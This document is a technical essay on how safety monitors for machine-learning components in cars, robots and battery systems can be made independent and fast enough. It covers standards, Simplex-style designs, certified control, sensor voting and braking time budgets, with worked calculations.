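Freedom from interference is a narrower requirement than independence. In ISO 26262, the standard for car electronics, it means that a failure in one element does not spread to another and violate a safety requirement. Software can interfere with another program mainly by overwriting its memory, using up its processor time or sending it bad data. Designers can prevent this with protected memory, fixed time budgets and checks on each message. But two programs can be free from interference and still make the same mistake, as the Airbus channels did. For independence,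 ISO 26262 also requires the absence of common-cause failures.

In layer of protection analysis, engineers in the process industries estimate how often something starts a dangerous sequence and multiply that by the chance that each protection fails. They leave a protection out of the calculation if the event that starts the sequence also disables it.

Suppose the controller that keeps a tank from overflowing fails once in 10 years, and a separate cut-off fails 1 time in 100 when it is needed. The tank then overflows about once in 1,000 years. But if the cut-off uses the controller's level sensor, and that sensor causes half of the controller's failures, the cut-off can't prevent those overflows. The tank then overflows about once in 20 years, although the cut-off may still pass 99% of its own tests.

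The same rule applies to a car's emergency brake. If the brake relies on the camera network's object list, it can't be credited as a safeguard against a person being missing from the list, but it can still be credited as one against a planning program that steers towards a person who is on it. Credit has to be judged for each combination of fault and detector, so labelling a detector "independent" on a block diagram is not enough.

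Fault injection tests these claims by breaking something on purpose. Engineers might freeze a processor, flip a bit or disconnect a sensor, and then check whether the detector makes the system safe in time. This is the most direct way to test a detector that seldom triggers in ordinary operation, but it covers only the faults that someone chooses to inject. Each of the 24 tasks in the Camry could be running or stopped, which gives more than 16 million combinations, and the outcome also depended on what the car and driver were doing. A test of the A330 with one false spike would have shown the algorithm working correctly, because exposing the gap required two spikes 1.2 seconds apart.

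### What standards ask of AI components

No single standard covers all of this for machine learning. The main documents divide the work as follows:

| Document | Scope | What it asks of an AI component |
|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508 (2010 edition) | Electronic safety systems in general | Methods of development and checking that suit conventional software, with no adequate route for a trained network |
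| ISO 26262 (2018) | Car electronics | Protection against malfunctions in the system around the AI model, including its conventional software |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | AI in road vehicles | Safety requirements for the AI model, with evidence about its data, training, testing and behaviour in use |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024) | AI and safety functions across industries | Guidance only, with no mandatory requirements |

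Cars with cameras, radar or lidar also need ISO 21448, which covers functional insufficiencies. ISO and IEC have worked on TS 22440, a successor to TR 5469 that is meant to set requirements.

Older standards are hard to apply to AI because they expect engineers to analyse how a program works. The IET, a British engineering institution, acknowledges in its guidance *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024) that AI methods differ greatly from the ones conventional standards recommend, and that developers need other arguments to fill the gap. Ericsson Klein and Alverstedt Karlsson (2026) tried to apply the standards to a camera system for controlling access to a dangerous area. Their bachelor's thesis, *Functional safety approval of an AI-based person-detecting safety product*, reports that there was still no universal standard for safety functions based on machine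 learning.

Ladkin criticises TR 5469 for covering only AI systems in which a conventional algorithm consults a learned model that holds knowledge. In a NASA experiment with a modified F-15 fighter, a neural network helped to control the aircraft directly. Ladkin argues that a safety function for such a system would have to sit between the controller and the parts that move the aircraft. He expects it to get its information from the same model of the aircraft and its surroundings that the controller uses. If so, an error in that model could cause errors in both.

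The safety standard ISO 26262 rates each hazard by how severe the harm could be, how often the situation arises and how easily people can control it. Hazards with the lowest rating need only ordinary quality management. In *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026), Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues at the chip maker Qualcomm argue that developers wrongly take this lowest rating to mean that an AI component cannot be dangerous.

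The detector in Abbaspour and colleagues' example is part of a driver-assistance system, which checks whether the road is suitable before it lets the driver release the steering wheel. Because the driver remains responsible for the car, the analysis assigns only ordinary quality management to the hazard of the feature switching on wrongly. But if the check wrongly classifies an unsuitable road as suitable, the driver may let go just when the car needs steering. They rate the possible harm as severe but probably survivable, and the situation as normally controllable. Under the standard's table, that combination requires a stricter rating unless the situation is rare.

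The example rests on an unmeasured assumption that the remaining risk is too high, so it does not show how common the problem is. It does show how detector designers can overlook a risk. If a company rates a component as unimportant because a person can step in, it may never examine whether that component's mistakes encourage the person to stop paying attention.

### A battery charge estimator and its monitor

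The division between the standards is easier to follow in a simpler system. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025) examines a neural network that estimates how much charge is left in a car's battery. If the estimate is too low, the car may keep charging a full battery. The battery can then overheat and, in extreme cases, enter thermal runaway, a self-sustaining rise in temperature.

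The network makes each estimate from 300 successive readings of voltage, current and temperature. A conventional monitor checks the voltage and temperature, and can withhold the estimate if it is unsafe. Skoglund and colleagues apply ISO/PAS 8800 to the neural network and ISO 26262 to the monitor and the rest of the system. This lets engineers place the strictest requirements on the monitor, a simple program they can analyse. But Skoglund and colleagues point out that the monitor must be able to intervene whichever way the network fails. Otherwise, the network itself must still meet some of the safety requirements.

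The researchers tested the network by injecting faults. A computer stores each reading as 64 bits, and they forced one bit at a time to stay at 0 or 1 while the battery discharged. They did this for 62 of the bits in each of the three inputs, a total of 372 combinations. Faults in the voltage readings caused the largest errors in the estimated charge. Temperature faults caused the smallest, even though some of them distorted the data the most, so the size of an input error did not reliably predict its effect.

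Some faults stayed hidden for much of the test. Sticking the eleventh bit of the voltage at 1 had no significant effect until the charge fell below about 44%. The software scales each reading to a number between 0 and 1, and that bit is already 1 for numbers from 0.5 up to 1. At 0.4, the fault would change the number to 1.6, which a monitor could catch by rejecting any number above 1. But a tenth bit stuck at 0 would change 0.8 to 0.05, which is within the permitted range. To catch that, the monitor would need to compare the reading with something else, such as a second voltage sensor.

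Skoglund and colleagues tested only the neural network and left evaluating the monitor's effectiveness to future work. The available data also came from discharging, but overcharging is a danger when the battery is plugged in.

The monitor's main weakness may be its reliance on voltage, which the network also uses in the published design. If they share a voltage sensor and it sticks at a harmless value, the estimate could be wrong and the monitor's voltage check would still pass. The temperature check might respond only after the battery had begun to overheat. Under the process-industry rule, the voltage check would not count as protection against this fault. Withholding the estimate is safe only if the charger stops when no estimate arrives. Engineers could test both points by freezing the shared voltage reading during charging and checking whether the current stops before the battery overheats.

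## How can a detector be given its own view of the world?

A second voltage sensor would give the battery monitor its own information, because voltage is one of the quantities it checks. Detection is harder on a car or a robot, where the detector has to infer from raw measurements whether something is in the way. Engineers have looked for ways to do this without adding a second neural network that fails in the same situations as the first.

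### A simple controller in reserve

Many of these designs descend from the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha pioneered for control systems. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) lists its three parts: a high-performance controller that is hard to verify, a simpler high-assurance controller that guarantees safety, and a decision module that switches to the simpler controller when the high-performance one is about to do something unsafe.

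Chow, Richmond and colleagues explain the switching rule in *Certified Control*. Designers define a safe region of states that excludes collisions and, within it, a recovery region of states from which the simple controller can still keep the system safe. The complex controller drives freely within the recovery region, and the simple controller takes over at its boundary.

For a car whose simple controller only brakes, the boundary is the stopping distance, vL + v²/(2a), where v is the speed, L the delay before the brakes act and a the deceleration. At 10 metres per second, with a delay of 0.1 seconds and a deceleration of 7.5 m/s², the car travels 1 metre before the brakes act and 6.7 metres while braking. The complex controller can therefore drive as long as the nearest obstacle is more than 7.7 metres ahead.

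This calculation needs the distance to the nearest obstacle. If that distance comes from the object list and the crouching person is missing from the list, the decision module never switches to the simple controller, so Simplex fails in the same way as the emergency brake that reads the list. Chow and colleagues point out that standard Simplex designs back up only the controller. Even if the sensors are duplicated, both controllers rely on the same software to interpret the sensor data.

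Proving a monitor's code correct doesn't give the monitor its own view of the world. *LeanSafeHRC* (Rashid, 2026) presents a monitor for robots that work beside people, with computer-checked proofs. The application supplies the measurements, so the proofs cover what the monitor does with a distance, but not whether the distance is right.

### A separate sensor with simple logic

The most direct remedy is to give the decision module its own sensors. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes a small rover whose cameras feed only the high-performance controller, while the safe controller and the monitor use only lidar. The software discards lidar points above the rover's height of 0.5 metres and reduces the rest to three distances, one straight ahead and one at 45 degrees to each side.

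*Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) applies the idea to cars. Its safety layer uses a conventional algorithm that separates lidar points on obstacles from points on the ground. The algorithm does not classify the obstacles, because the outline of the occupied space is enough to avoid a collision. It is simple enough to analyse that the researchers could derive a guarantee that it always detects an obstacle at distance x if the obstacle's height is at least kx + b, where k and b depend on the lidar and the settings.

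The guarantee leads to a speed limit. If D is the distance within which the algorithm is certain to detect an obstacle, minus a safety margin, the car can always stop in time below

v_max = √((aL)² + 2aD) − aL

In their simulated car, the speed limit for an obstacle 0.75 metres high was 17.7 metres per second (64 km/h), which corresponds to a guaranteed detection distance, D, of about 21 metres. D would be shorter for a person lying down, who is lower than that obstacle. If it were 10 metres, the speed limit would be about 12 metres per second (44 km/h). The researchers assumed a delay of 10 milliseconds, but the safety layer's slowest measured times add up to 48 milliseconds. Using the longer delay would lower the 17.7 limit only slightly, to 17.4 metres per second.

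Bansal and colleagues tested the algorithm on 16 clear-weather scenes from Waymo's public driving data. An automatic comparison matched its detections to 7,402 of the 7,565 labelled obstacles that posed a risk of collision. The researchers inspected the other 163 by hand and concluded that the algorithm had missed nothing. They attributed 153 to inaccurate labels and 10 to a vehicle that the algorithm had split into two objects. The result is encouraging, but the labels include the same obstacles in frame after frame, so the test covered far fewer than 7,565 separate cases, and the researchers were judging their own design.

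They then deleted the obstacle from the main system's object list in simulations. Below the speed limit, the outcomes were the same as for a car that braked from the first moment. Above it, there were more collisions.

The guarantee covers only obstacles that stand still or move away from the car, so it applies to the crouching person but not to someone who steps into the road. The safety layer also brakes only for obstacles missing from the main system's list, so an entry in that list can still disable the protection. If the main system lists a deer and drives into it anyway, the safety layer does not brake. Bansal and colleagues chose this because the safety layer cannot determine whether hitting the deer is the least bad option.

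#### The price in needless braking

A safety layer that brakes without classifying objects has to treat everything nearby as a hazard. In *Synergistic Simplex*, Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of this in the CARLA driving simulator. They placed an obstacle in the next lane, close to the car's own, and made the driving network miss it. Without the safety layer, the car passed the obstacle safely in all ten runs. With it, the car braked to a stop in nine runs and completed the route in one.

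The researchers then let the safety layer use the driving network's estimate of where the lanes were. The safety layer still braked for obstacles in the car's own lane, but only eased off the accelerator for those in the next lane. The car now completed seven of ten runs.

This reintroduces some dependence, and *Synergistic Simplex* offers a rule for when it is acceptable. The rule represents the driving software as a graph, with functions as points and arrows showing the flow of information. The safety layer may use a function's output if no path of arrows connects that function, in either direction, with the one being monitored. The rule excludes anything that feeds into the monitored function because a single error there could mislead both that function and the safety layer.

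The rule is useful, but it only traces the flow of information. In the experiment, the same trained model produced both the lane positions and the object detections, using the same cameras and lidar. Low sun or a gap in the training data could cause errors in both, even though no information flows between them. The researchers assumed that the lanes were correct and that no sensor failed, so the experiment could not reveal such shared errors.

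Suppose that a lane error alone causes an accident 10% of the time, that an unprotected missed obstacle causes one 90% of the time, and that a lane error misleads the safety layer half the time. By the paper's formulas, when a lane error and a missed obstacle occur together, the chance of an accident is 10% if the safety layer doesn't use the lanes, about 50% if it does, and 91% if there is no safety layer. The paper calls the added risk from using the lanes marginal, which is true only if the two errors rarely coincide.

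Information can flow more safely from the safety layer to the main system. In a separate test, the safety layer sent the missed obstacle's location to the main planner and requested a new plan before braking. The car completed 29 of 39 runs. The safety layer still checks the new plan and can brake if it is unsafe, so this link does not let the main system mislead it.

### Comparing the object list with occupied space

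An occupancy grid is a map of the car's surroundings divided into small squares, each with a probability that something is there. Buerkle, Geissler and colleagues (2021), in *Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving*, build one from lidar points, after removing the ground and anything the car can pass under. They compare it with the object list in both directions:

- If a square is probably occupied but no listed object covers it, the list has missed something.
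- If a listed object covers no square that is probably occupied, the object may not exist.

In the tests, "probably" meant at least 80%. If lidar points from the crouching person raised a square's probability to 90%, and the object list had no row for that spot, the monitor would report a missed object. The comparison does not need to identify the person.

The size of the squares limits how small an error the monitor can find. An object can shift within a square without changing the map, so the monitor is certain to notice an error only if it is at least √2 × (square size + safety margin), plus an allowance for measurement uncertainty. With squares of 0.5 metres and a margin of 0.1 metres, that is 0.85 metres before the allowance. In practice the monitor found over 90% of errors above 0.7 metres, and with squares of 0.2 metres it found errors above 0.4 metres. It works reliably only when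 the list places an object too far away. An object listed too close makes the car more cautious, so Buerkle and colleagues consider that error less dangerous.

The grid contains no speeds, so a second check tests whether each object's movement is physically plausible. It found sudden speed errors above 2 metres per second, but constant errors only above 6 metres per second (22 km/h). That threshold is too high for pedestrians, because an object list that showed a running person as standing still could pass.

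The grid check raised no false alarms until the noise in object positions reached about 0.3 metres, and the plausibility check's false alarm rate stayed below 5 in 1,000. That rate could still be too high, because if it applies to each object at each update, a car tracking 30 objects ten times a second might get up to 1.5 false alarms per second.

The experiments also gave the monitor more independence than it would have in most cars. The object list came from the simulator's record of the scene, with errors added, so it shared no sensor with the grid. The monitor found only about 90% of errors at the intersection because other objects sometimes blocked the lidar's view. Buerkle and colleagues expect a better score when the main system uses real sensors, since it would not list hidden objects either. But the score would improve only because both systems missed the same objects. The monitor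 cannot stop the car itself, and a separate monitor of the planning software handles the response.

### A vote among perception paths

The *Connected Dependability Cage* runs several AI models side by side and has two monitors that act through the driving system's own interfaces. One monitor calculates a safe zone around the car from its speed, steering angle and braking distance, then compares the objects that the models report inside that zone. If one model deviates too far from the others, a voter excludes it and the software combines the rest.

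As in Mobileye's proposal, the vote helps only if the models rarely make the same mistake. If two camera networks trained on similar data miss the crouching person while a lidar model detects something, a majority vote would discard the only correct answer.

The car could instead stop whenever any one model reports an obstacle. If three models each independently miss 10% of hazards, a majority vote misses 2.8% and the "any one" rule misses 0.1%. But if each model also independently raises a false alarm on 1% of decisions, a majority vote raises one on 0.03% and the "any one" rule on 3%. Majority voting can reduce false alarms but miss more hazards than the "any one" rule, which may make it a poor choice for an emergency brake.

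The team tried the design on a Volkswagen ID.3 in a car park. The test used only two models, so there could be no majority. The researchers put a box with a picture of a car on it in the road. The camera model classified it as a truck, the lidar model did not assign it a class, and the disagreement triggered an emergency stop once the box was inside the safe zone.

The other monitor looks for scenes unlike the training data. When a person lay down in the car's path, the monitor flagged the unusual posture and the car stopped. After the engineers retrained the perception model on that scene, the monitor no longer raised an alarm, so stopping for the person depended on the main driving software alone.

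The design also includes a fallback that does not use AI. It groups lidar points and fits simple shapes to them, such as cylinders for pedestrians. It might not recognise a person lying down. The researchers did not test switching to the fallback, and they report no rates of missed hazards or false alarms.

### Why a conventional monitor has to compromise

Chow and colleagues argue that giving the monitor its own perception cannot fully solve the problem. They want a monitor to be verifiable, honest, and sound. A verifiable monitor is simple enough to prove correct or test exhaustively. An honest monitor intervenes only when necessary. A sound monitor keeps the car safe across a wide range of typical conditions instead of merely making a crash less severe.

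A monitor can easily be sound by never letting the car move, or honest by never intervening. To be both, it has to distinguish real hazards from harmless objects, which takes sophisticated perception that is too complex to verify. For example, a simple monitor might brake when 10% of the lidar points ahead come from something nearby, but a motorcycle can fill less than 10% of the view. If the designers lower the threshold to catch the motorcycle, snowflakes may trigger the brake. A filter could remove the snow but would make the monitor much more complicated.

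The argument is informal, so it is worth comparing with real designs. Chow and colleagues discuss automatic emergency braking and Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, Mobileye's rules for keeping safe distances. Perception Simplex provides a third case:

| Monitor | Verifiable? | Honest? | Sound? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic emergency braking with radar | Largely | Mostly | No, it may brake too late |
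| Responsibility-Sensitive Safety with the car's full perception | No | Yes, if the perception is right | Yes, if the perception is right |
| Perception Simplex | Its central detection step is | No, it stops for obstacles in the next lane | Only for stationary obstacles below a speed limit |

Automatic emergency braking fits the argument fairly well. A car travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) needs almost 27 metres to stop at 7.5 m/s². If the system delays braking until the obstacle is 15 metres away, when a crash is more certain, the car still hits it at about 13 metres per second (48 km/h). Braking early enough to prevent the crash would also stop the car for obstacles it was about to steer around. Even late braking can be a false alarm, as in ISO's example of a car that brakes for a road sign.

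However, a simple brake may not have to act as late as it does in today's cars. Part of the delay exists because a human driver may still steer or brake. A driverless car has no such driver, so its designers could let the brake act sooner, as long as the planning software keeps a larger distance from obstacles.

The experiments with Perception Simplex are stronger evidence for the argument. Its designers started with a detector they could analyse, found that it stopped the car too often, and reduced the problem by adding information from a neural network they could not verify. How severe the conflict is depends on the surroundings. On a fenced factory floor where nobody should be present while a machine runs, a simple laser scanner can come close to having all three properties.

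### Making the main system supply the evidence

Certified control is Chow and colleagues' way around the conflict. Finding evidence that the road is clear is hard, but checking that evidence can be easy. The main system therefore does the finding and the monitor only checks:

1. The sensors sign their measurements cryptographically, so that other software cannot alter them unnoticed.
2. The main system proposes an action, such as continuing straight ahead, and selects signed measurements to support it. Together these form a certificate.
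3. The monitor checks the signatures and whether the measurements are sufficient.
4. If they are, the action goes ahead. Otherwise the monitor blocks it or substitutes a safer one.

For driving straight ahead, the evidence consists of lidar points. Each point shows that a laser beam travelled a certain distance from the car without hitting anything. The monitor requires points beyond the stopping distance that cover the whole lane without large gaps. The main system can leave out reflections from snowflakes because the remaining points still cover the lane.

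Suppose the main system has missed the crouching person. Once the person is within the stopping distance, the beams that hit them end too soon to count as evidence that the lane is clear. That leaves a gap in the evidence about as wide as the person, so the monitor rejects the certificate. The car may drive on only with evidence that the lane is clear, whereas in a conventional design it drives on unless the monitor finds a hazard. The sensors would also need to sign the time of each measurement, since an old scan of an empty road would otherwise pass.

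Chow and colleagues built this on a one-tenth-scale model car. They dropped confetti in front of it to simulate snow, and the monitor correctly accepted the certificate. They then used plastic cables to simulate fallen branches and made the main system mistake them for snow. The monitor found the gaps and rejected the certificate. The monitor's code was 82 lines long, compared with 2,231 for the main system's part.

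The monitor does not avoid the compromise entirely. The permitted gap was 3.5 centimetres at 3.7 metres, which grows to 90 centimetres at 96 metres, the stopping distance at 70 mph (113 km/h). At that distance the monitor could rule out a car but not a motorcycle. It can also miss horizontal bars, which can fall between the lidar's 16 rows of beams. A paper bag leaves the same gap as a rock, so the monitor would stop the car for either.

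A certificate for lane markings was less successful. The monitor checked whether the proposed lines were parallel, the right distance apart and visible in the signed image. It caught several mistakes by openpilot, a driver-assistance program, but also rejected correct lines when the paint had faded or other cars hid them. Each check took about 0.18 seconds on a laptop, which the researchers consider too slow for a real car.

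With certified control, the main perception software no longer has to be trusted, but the sensors still do. If the lidar wrongly measures a clear path, it will still sign that measurement. Chow and colleagues suggest that the monitor could have its own lidar and use the certificate only as a guide to where to look. A single sensor fault would then be less likely to cause errors in both the monitor and the main software.

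### Stopping without the main system

Unlike the occupancy grid, certified control and Perception Simplex can override the main system's commands, because they act between the driving software and the brakes. But braking is not always the safest response, for example in a tunnel. *Architecting Safety Supervisors for High Levels of Automated Driving* (Törngren, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) therefore proposes a safety supervisor with its own sensing, analysis and planning, so that it can pull over if the main system fails.

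A supervisor that can change lanes as well as brake has more ways to reach a safe state, but it is also more complicated. It needs to detect vehicles approaching from behind as well as what is ahead, and an error in detecting those vehicles could cause a crash that braking would not. The design's two channels also share steering, brakes and power, which Törngren and colleagues assume engineers can largely make fault-tolerant.

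### Detecting people near machines

Factories have used separate detectors for decades. A light barrier, a pressure-sensitive floor plate or a laser scanner can stop a robot when someone enters its area. These devices need no information from the robot's software, and engineers can wire them directly to its stop circuit. *KoARob* (Bermuth, Poeppel and Reif) describes light barriers and floor plates as very reliable, but too restrictive for close cooperation because the robot stops even if the person is in no danger.

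A more flexible barrier can reduce needless stops. *Robot Safety Monitoring using Programmable Light Curtains* (2024) describes sensors that create a virtual curtain close around a robot arm and adjust it as the arm moves. If anything crosses the curtain, the system commands the robot to stop. In the paper, two sensors monitored four arms. But the curtain follows the arm's reported position, so a wrong report could leave part of the arm outside it.

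None of these devices can distinguish a hand from a head. Bermuth and colleagues tested a robot that placed parcels on a table for a worker to open and inspect. They wanted to let the robot come close to the worker's hands but keep it further from the head. Five stereo cameras filmed the worker, and three AI models with different designs estimated the positions of the worker's joints. The software set a separate safety distance around each body part and stopped the robot if it came within that distance. It also stopped the robot if new data failed to arrive.

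The researchers tested the models on 1,100 labelled images of ten people. Individually, the three models missed 0.4%, 0.7% and none of the people, but each placed some joints more than 50 centimetres from their true position. The researchers tried two ways of combining them:

| Rule | Largest joint error | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the robot if the three models disagree | 45 cm | Stops in 21% of images |
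| Treat every position any model reports as occupied | 30 cm | 12% of reported joints are more than 50 cm from a real one |

The 30 centimetres is the distance needed to include every joint in this test set, so a new worker or posture could produce a larger error, even though Bermuth and colleagues describe the result as 100% reliability. Even 1,100 independent images without a miss would be compatible with a true miss rate of nearly 3 in 1,000, and these images were not independent, because many came from the same few seconds of video.

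The three models also share the cameras, and one small computer compares their results with the robot's position. The stop command goes through the robot's own control interface. For these reasons, the system falls into the most basic structural category of ISO 13849, the standard for machine controls. But the researchers calculate that a single safety system for the whole robot would need the second-highest of five performance levels. They acknowledge that certification would require much longer testing.

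#### When nine pictures are one

*Dependable Person Detection using AI in Industrial Environments* (Kurzidem, Matic-Flierl and colleagues, 2026) reports much worse results on deliberately difficult images. The AI model missed 1,897 of 7,532 labelled people, or 25%. Many were partly hidden, bending down or in unusual clothing.

The researchers required fewer than 1 dangerous failure in 100,000 hours. They calculate that if the model has a 0.25 probability of missing a person in one image, the probability that it misses the same person in nine successive images is 0.25⁹, or about 4 in a million. They stress that this calculation holds only if the errors are independent. A person tying a shoe stays bent down for all nine images, so the model may miss them every time.

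The units don't match either, because the requirement is a rate per hour and the calculation gives a probability for each group of nine images. A camera that takes ten images a second produces 4,000 such groups an hour. Even if the errors were independent, with a person present throughout, the model would miss the person in all nine images of a group about 0.016 times an hour, which is about 1,600 times the limit.

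Kurzidem and colleagues back up the AI model with a conventional motion detector, which can detect a person the model does not recognise. The detector uses the same cameras as the model, and both may miss someone who keeps still. It also has trouble telling people from the transport vehicles that share the floor, and the robot is not supposed to stop for those vehicles.

AI cameras may be safer to use when added to a robot that is already safe without them. Bermuth and colleagues suggest this for robots that stop on contact, where the cameras would only help avoid unpleasant touches. The arrangement is no longer independent if the cameras can also switch off the simpler protection, for example by making a laser scanner ignore someone.

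### Contact and the space under a vehicle

Lidar and cameras cover the area right next to a vehicle poorly. In their test on Waymo's data, Bansal and colleagues excluded 5,194 labelled objects, about 5% of the total, because the objects were closer to the vehicle than the nearest point where a laser beam reached the ground. A person against the bumper can be in this gap, as the Cruise crash showed, and a person under the car is almost certainly in it.

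Contact sensors can provide part of this view. Robots with built-in collision detection stop when they hit something, but Bermuth and colleagues note that this limits their speed and the loads they can carry, since the contact must not injure anyone. A car cannot meet that condition at normal speeds, but its contact sensor could still prevent a second injury by showing where the impact occurred and keeping the car stationary.

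A strip of pressure switches along the bumper would be enough to locate the impact, without any image recognition. The crash might destroy the strip, so its circuit should carry a current while intact, and a break in the current should register as contact. A loose cable would then keep the car parked instead of letting it drive without a working detector. Minor bumps and stones could cause false alarms, which would be dangerous if each one made the car brake on a motorway, but would matter much less if the signal only stopped a stationary car from setting off.

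Short-range distance sensors under the vehicle could point at the road. On a flat surface, each one should measure the same known distance, and a shorter reading would mean something is in the way. Snow, leaves and kerbs would also shorten the reading, and mud could cover the sensor. Capacitive sensors, which respond to a nearby body, are less suitable. Bermuth and colleagues give the range of these sensors as a few centimetres, so one on the underside of a car could miss an arm lying flat on the road.

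There seem to be few public measurements of how well such sensors work on robotaxis. Useful tests would place dummies in different positions under a car, after an impact that may have damaged the sensors, and count the missed dummies and the false alarms from snow and debris. They should also check that the sensors can hold the brakes on while the driving software tells the car to move.

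## How quickly must a fault be detected and acted on?

A sensor under a car can work perfectly and still be useless if its signal arrives after the wheels have started to turn. A detector protects people only if the rest of the safety function also finishes in time:

time from fault to harm > detection time + decision time + time to reach a safe state

The left side of the inequality is the time budget, and any of the three terms on the right can use it up. In ISO 26262, this budget is the fault-tolerant time interval, defined as the minimum time from the occurrence of a fault to a possible hazardous event (*Process Improvements for Determining Fault Tolerant Time Intervals*, 2024). Because it is a minimum, engineers have to plan for the fastest route to harm, not the usual one. *Centralization potential of automotive E/E architectures* (2024) states that the time to detect and confirm a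 fault, plus the time to react and enter the safe state, must be shorter than this interval.

The interval is harder to measure than to define. According to *Process Improvements for Determining Fault Tolerant Time Intervals*, engineers can record exactly when a fault occurs but rely on subjective judgement to decide when the hazardous event begins. ISO 26262 calls for dividing the interval into parts but gives very little guidance on how, according to *A Fault Tolerant Time Interval Process for Functional Safety Development* (2019). With a neural network, the starting point is unclear too. A gap in its training may have no effect for years, so it makes more sense to measure the interval from when a situation activates the gap, for example when a crouching person first comes into view.

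*Behavior Trees in Functional Safety Supervisors for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) tested a supervisor that triggers an emergency stop when the vehicle exceeds a safety tolerance. The supervisor took longer to detect an injected fault when it developed gradually into a hazard. In one run, the vehicle came to a stop 1.07 seconds after detection. Braking at 7 m/s² reduces speed by only 27 km/h in that time, so the vehicle was probably moving slowly.

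Reacting to a fault can take longer than detecting it. *A Multilayered Security Infrastructure for Connected Vehicles* (2023) applies the same intervals to cyberattacks. One of its responses, rearranging the car's software containers (separately packaged programs), took up to 1.71 seconds. A car at 50 km/h travels 24 metres in that time.

Making a detector independent can itself add delay. *Centralization potential of automotive E/E architectures* notes that delays grow when a function is spread over many components. Moving everything to one central computer shortens the delays but creates a single point of failure.

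### A person 20 metres ahead

Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h (13.9 metres per second) when a person appears 20 metres ahead. If the car brakes at 7 m/s², it needs v²/(2a) = 13.8 metres to stop. The car covers the remaining 6.2 metres in 0.45 seconds, so it has that long to detect the person and decide to brake.

The car can stop in time because braking delays its arrival. At a constant speed it would reach the person in 1.44 seconds, while braking to a standstill takes 2 seconds. But its average speed while braking is half its initial speed, so it travels only as far as it would in half the braking time at its initial speed. Braking therefore uses v/(2a), or 0.99 seconds, of the 1.44 seconds, which leaves the same 0.45 seconds.

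A detector that applies the brakes after 0.1 seconds stops the car in about 15 metres. If the detector waits for five camera frames, at ten frames per second, the car travels 6.9 metres in the 0.5 seconds before braking. That leaves 13.1 metres, slightly less than the car needs to stop, and it hits the person at about 11 km/h. If the detector waited for only four frames, the car would stop 0.7 metres before reaching the person. Real brakes also take time to build up pressure, which leaves less of the 0.45 seconds for detection.

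### What waiting for confirmation buys

Designers make detectors wait to reduce false alarms, but the wait helps less when errors persist, as they often do in nearly identical frames.

If each false detection has an 80% chance of continuing into the next frame, 41% of them (0.8⁴) last at least five frames. Waiting four more frames therefore removes only 59% of the false alarms and adds a 0.4-second delay.

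Requiring five detections in a row also delays the response to real people, and every missed frame restarts the count. If the detector finds a real person in 90% of frames, and misses are independent from frame to frame, the average wait rises from 5 frames to 6.9, or about 0.7 seconds. If it misses the person because of their posture, it may never get five detections in a row.

A second sensor can confirm a detection without the wait, but requiring both to agree makes the car miss more people. If a camera and a radar each independently miss 10% of people, the pair misses 19%.

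### Warning and braking times in government tests

NHTSA has measured how much time automatic emergency brakes leave. In *An Evaluation of Light-Vehicle Automatic Emergency Brake System Responses*, Forkenbrock, Zeits and colleagues (2026) drove four cars towards dummy bicycles and motorcycles on a test track. The drivers released the accelerator within half a second of the warning but never braked. The team counted braking as starting when the car's deceleration reached a quarter of the acceleration due to gravity.

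The table gives the results at 50 km/h with a stationary bicycle directly ahead. Each time is how long the car would take to hit the bicycle if it kept its speed.

| Car | Warning | Start of braking | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subaru Crosstrek | 2.6–2.7 s | 1.04–1.09 s | No contact in five runs |
| Toyota Corolla | 2.1–2.2 s | 1.09–1.14 s | No contact in five runs |
| Cadillac Lyriq | 2.1–3.0 s | 0.96–1.08 s | No contact in four runs |
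| Tesla Model 3 | 1.86 s | 0.48 s | Hit at 27.6 km/h in its only run |

Three of the cars started braking close to the last moment the worked example allows, 0.99 seconds before the collision. The Model 3 started about half a second later. Braking at a steady 7 m/s², it would have hit the dummy at 36 km/h, so it must have braked harder or already lost some speed.

The delay seems to have come mostly from deciding to brake rather than from detecting the bicycle, because every car warned its driver about a second or more before it braked. The Model 3 could have stopped comfortably if it had braked when it gave the warning. A false warning does little harm, so a car can warn on weaker evidence than it needs for braking. Driver-assistance systems also give the driver time to act before they brake. The tests don't show why the Model 3 braked so late. Its reliance on cameras alone may not be the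 reason, since the Crosstrek also used only cameras.

At 80 km/h, a car that brakes at 7 m/s² must start earlier, at least 1.59 seconds before the projected collision, to stop in time. The Crosstrek started braking at about 1.2 seconds and hit the bicycle in all three runs. The Corolla started at about 1.6 seconds and completed all five runs with fewer than three impacts, the number that would have ended the series.

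The tests also include an error that persisted from one run to the next. At 10 km/h, the Crosstrek hit a stationary, off-centre motorcycle dummy in all three runs, warning its driver but barely braking. With another manufacturer's dummy in the same position, it avoided contact in all five runs. The engineers switched the car off and on between runs, so a temporary software state is an unlikely cause. If something about the scene causes an error, repeating the check won't help, whether across separate runs, as here, or across successive camera frames.

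Forkenbrock and colleagues tested in daylight and good weather, and did too few runs to draw statistical conclusions. They did not measure unnecessary braking, so the results can't show how many more false alarms earlier braking would cause.

### How design can lengthen the budget

Driving more slowly helps in two ways, because the car takes longer to arrive and needs less distance to stop. With the person still 20 metres ahead and braking at 7 m/s², the time left for detection and decision changes as follows:

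| Speed | Stopping distance after braking starts | Time left to detect and decide |
|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 5.0 m | 1.8 s |
| 40 km/h | 8.8 m | 1.0 s |
| 50 km/h | 13.8 m | 0.45 s |
| 60 km/h | 19.8 m | 0.01 s |

Slowing from 50 to 40 km/h more than doubles the available time. The detector that waits for five frames would then stop the car with more than 5 metres to spare. At 60 km/h, even a detector that acts on the first frame would act too late to stop the car in time.

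A car can also respond in steps, starting with one that is easy to reverse. Suppose it brakes gently, at 2 m/s², after the first frame and at 7 m/s² only after the fifth. From 50 km/h, it stops about 1 metre short of the person instead of hitting them at 11 km/h. If the alarm is false, the car has lost only about 3 km/h by the fifth frame and can speed up again.

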